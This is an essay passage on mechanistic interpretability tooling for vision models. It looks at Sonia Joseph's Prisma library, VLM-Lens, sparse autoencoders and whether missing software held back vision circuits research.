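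Results are also hard to combine if everyone studies a different model. Language researchers could avoid this by all using GPT-2. Sparse autoencoders make a common reference even more important, because two teams that train their own on the same network will get different lists of features. If one team reports that feature 900 detects wheels, the other can't look up the same feature unless both downloaded the same trained autoencoder. Microscope's links had solved this problem for the neurons in InceptionV1.

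Beginners also need a working example, a network small enough to experiment on and someone to ask, because they usually learn by repeating a known result and then changing something. By the end of 2022, a newcomer to vision circuits would have found notebooks that no longer ran on Colab and a journal that had stopped publishing.

Finally, a result that only its author can run is hard to check. Dumas describes an update to a popular library of language models that caused "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". In some models, each layer had returned a bundle whose first item was the activations. After the update, it returned the activations directly. Consider an ordinary line of older code:

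```python
activations = output[0]
```

Before the update, this line fetched the activations for every example in a batch, but afterwards it fetched them for the first example only, possibly without raising an error. Dumas's own library, nnterp, tests every model as it loads, and caught the change on the first day. Somebody with private code might have missed it and published the wrong numbers.

A tool that would solve these problems can still go unbuilt for years. Suppose a library takes twelve months of work and saves each project one month. Across twenty projects, the field saves a net eight months, but no single project has a reason to spend twelve months to save one. This is the best argument for taking missing tools seriously, because it explains how a barrier that a few people could remove might hold back a whole field.

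However, a small field may lack tools because it is small. By the same arithmetic, a library used by only five projects would take seven months more work than it saved.

The history of language research supports both readings. Dumas writes that early researchers inserted their hooks by hand, and that specialised libraries appeared as the field matured. Elhage and colleagues published their first circuits in 2021, before TransformerLens existed, using Garcon, which Anthropic's staff had built for the purpose. So the lack of a public tool didn't stop well-funded researchers who had already decided to study language. TransformerLens probably mattered much more to later researchers.

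### Prisma

Sonia Joseph began Prisma as an adaptation of TransformerLens while she was a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The code goes back to 2023, according to the reference list of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of how vision transformers count. She and Nanda announced Prisma in March 2024.

The first version put hooks into standard vision transformers, a small version of CLIP and a transformer for video. It also included nine tiny vision transformers, trained by two of her collaborators, so that beginners could study a behaviour in isolation. Three notebooks covered the basics, and the announcement listed open problems for readers to try.

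It also showed what the library could do. A vision transformer has an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches of the image. The network's last step reads its answer from that token. Prisma can apply the same step to any patch at any layer:

scores for patch p at layer l = W · x(p, l)

Here x(p, l) is the patch's running total at that layer, and W is the table of weights that normally turns the class token into 1,000 label scores. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Training uses W only on the class token at the end of the network, so the scores for ordinary patches could have been meaningless. But in a photograph of a cat in a toilet, patches on the cat scored highest for cat, and patches on the toilet scored highest for toilet. The network had roughly outlined the objects, although nobody had trained it to. Joseph displayed each patch's highest-scoring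 label as an emoji.

The method also showed how the network's answer forms. Just before the ninth block of layers, the network classified the cat as a dog, and it was correct one block later. Some labels were odd, such as "bagel" for the middle of a green apple, partly because the network has to choose from 1,000 labels whatever the input.

In another demonstration, Joseph changed the network's answer from tabby cat to Border collie by replacing what a single attention head, head 4 of layer 11, had gathered at the class token. The head had been collecting information from the cat's ears and face. Other heads, in the first layer, attended to the corners or edges of the image. These were preliminary results from a few images, chosen to advertise the software, but each would have taken much longer to get without it.

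The library grew over the following year. In November 2024, Snyk's page for *vit-prisma* listed nine contributors, 31 open issues and a most recent commit 18 days old. The last packaged release was nine months old, dating from around the time of the announcement. Lucid had also gone long periods without a release, so commits are a better measure of activity for both projects.

By the time of the 2025 paper, Prisma covered more than 75 vision and video transformers and included more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders, along with code for training new ones. Joseph and colleagues wanted people without much computing power to be able to take part, and training autoencoders is one of the more computationally demanding steps.

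They reported two surprises about the autoencoders themselves. First, good ones for vision had many more features active at once than is usual for language. That is awkward for circuits research, because a circuit is easier to read if only a few features are active. The second surprise came from a standard test in which a program replaces a layer's activations x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and lets the network carry on:

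change in loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x

The change in loss should be positive, because the reconstruction always misses something and the network should do worse without it. In some cases the change was negative, so the network did slightly better with the reconstruction. The autoencoder may have dropped some noise along with the information, but a lower loss alone can't show that.

### Tools for models that combine images and text

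Prisma worked best with image-only networks and CLIP. Even fewer tools exist for the many newer models that take an image and a question and answer in words. In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote that every earlier toolkit they knew of for such models supported only one model. Adapting TransformerLens was possible but took substantial engineering. Their toolkit, VLM-Lens, supports 16 models and more than 30 variants, and stores the activations of any chosen layer in a database.

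The models often need conflicting versions of other software, so VLM-Lens gives each model a separate installation. Lucid's users faced much the same problem on Colab, but VLM-Lens's developers planned for it.

To try out the toolkit, Sheta and colleagues trained small classifiers to read facts about a scene, such as an object's colour, from the activations of eight models. They trained a second set on shuffled answers to check how well a classifier could do by memorising. Colour was the easiest property to read. In one model, LLaVA-1.5, the classifiers trained on the correct answers did only slightly better than those trained on shuffled ones. Even when a classifier succeeds, this test can't show whether the model uses the information.

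*DreamReader* (2026) describes a toolkit for text-to-image models. According to the paper, tools for vision are still newer and "less unified" than those for language, and text-to-image models lack a library for training sparse autoencoders like those available for other models. If missing tools were the only obstacle, researchers should still be badly neglecting text-to-image models.

### Did research pick up?

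In an undated charter, Prisma's developers wrote that the project will have worked if there is "a renaissance" in research on models that handle images or other non-text data. They expected a cascade of papers, blog posts and code, with small communities forming around particular subjects.

More research has followed the Prisma paper. *Granular Concept Circuits* appeared four months later and traced circuits in both convolutional networks and transformers. In February 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues) extended circuit tracing to models that combine images and text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) followed in November. But this work falls short of a revival. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), from the same autumn, still calls mechanistic interpretability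 for vision transformers "emerging".

The dates also make it hard to credit Prisma with the increase. Of the six later circuits projects that Żukowska and colleagues list, one is from 2022 and three came out between April and June 2024, within about three months of Prisma's announcement. Work on those three had almost certainly started before the announcement. Sparse autoencoders had also just become popular in language research, and would have encouraged work on vision even without a new library.

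Citations are a better guide to Prisma's own influence, though they mix real use with passing mentions. At least eight papers from October 2025 to August 2026 cite it. They include the study of counting, as well as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) and *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which tries to train CLIP to be easier to interpret. *IRIS* and the papers on VLM-Lens and DreamReader mention Prisma in their surveys of existing tools.

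The remaining two clearly used it. Żukowska and colleagues, who work at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany and have no evident connection to Prisma, took from it a ready-made set of label scores for CLIP. They also used it to bring over two language methods for comparison with their own. The simpler of these estimates how much each connection matters instead of testing it:

estimated effect = (contribution with the object − contribution without it) × gradient

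If a component contributes 3 with a zebra in the picture and 0 without it, and the network's score rises by 0.5 per unit of contribution, the estimated effect is 1.5. This method is fast because one calculation gives the gradients for all connections, but it assumes that the effect stays proportional over the whole range from 0 to 3.

On the vision transformers, the estimates were hardly better than removing connections at random. A refined version, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two images, did better but still needed far more connections than the researchers' own slower method. They had invented the slower method themselves, so the comparison may overstate its advantage. Prisma made it practical to try the language methods on images, and the researchers found that they didn't transfer well. Part of the gap between vision and language research was therefore a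 lack of suitable methods, which copying software from language research would not have fixed.

They would also probably have studied vision anyway. Two of the four had co-written another paper on vision circuits that came out two months earlier.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), the other clear case, proposes a way to label neurons and features. For one experiment, the researchers used two of Prisma's trained autoencoders for CLIP. For two other experiments, they trained their own, one on everyday photographs and one on pictures of skin lesions. Prisma saved them time, but they could evidently have done the project without it.

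The best example of a tool drawing people in is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It is mainly a study of language models and tests whether trained autoencoders do any better than ones with random weights. The researchers added a check on CLIP, using ready-made autoencoders from Joseph's team for four of its layers. They probably would not have trained four vision autoencoders just for an appendix. Some features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than those of the random autoencoders, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. Sharing tools carries a risk, because everyone who downloads a released autoencoder also gets any flaws it has.

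One of Prisma's contributors also used it for research. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs*, Stevinson (2025) found it useful for seeing what happens to a network's features during an adversarial attack. He had improved Prisma's support for CLIP and for evaluating autoencoders, so his use of it shows only that its developers wanted the tool for themselves.

### Which came first

Joseph had also chosen vision before she had a library for it, and she built Prisma because the existing software made this research difficult. When readers of the Prisma announcement asked about other kinds of data, she replied that there was "a lot to exploit with CLIP and ViTs" and that these would be the focus for a while. She was interested in audio, but not at the expense of vision.

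Others were doing the same at about that time. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* announced eight autoencoders for a larger version of CLIP, each trained on about 4.5 million images, to spare other researchers the "drudgery" of training them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* came with its own code and trained models. Both were available before the Prisma paper. Several groups built similar tools independently within a year or so, which indicates that the demand existed before the tools did.

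Researchers wanted a way to record and change activations in transformers, which Lucid had never provided. An updated Lucid would therefore not have helped Joseph much. Prisma is of little use for tracing a curve detector in InceptionV1, but Lucent could still be used for that. It had supported the network since 2020, but this did not revive the research.

Vision researchers also had plenty of software for interpretability in general. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists several toolkits for explaining image networks, including Captum and its TensorFlow counterpart Xplique, and says most of them concentrate on localisation, meaning which part of an image affected the answer. Researchers had built tools for the questions most of them were asking, which were not about circuits, so the few who studied circuits had to write their own code.

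### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker makes the general argument that tools steer research. She says an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Many of the basic ideas were decades old before researchers began running the networks on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two such cores and four GPUs.

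Hooker's argument does not fit the end of the circuits thread well. Olah moved from a network that had tools and ran well on common hardware to expensive models with no comparable tools, and her argument would lead us to expect the opposite.

The missing-tools explanation fits the years after 2022 better. By then language researchers had a lot of software for transformers, and anyone studying a vision transformer could adapt it, as Joseph did. The software was much less useful for convolutional networks like InceptionV1, which have no attention heads and no comparable running total. This may partly explain why most of the new circuits research on images concerns transformers. But vision transformers had also become common by then, so researchers had reason to study them regardless of the software.
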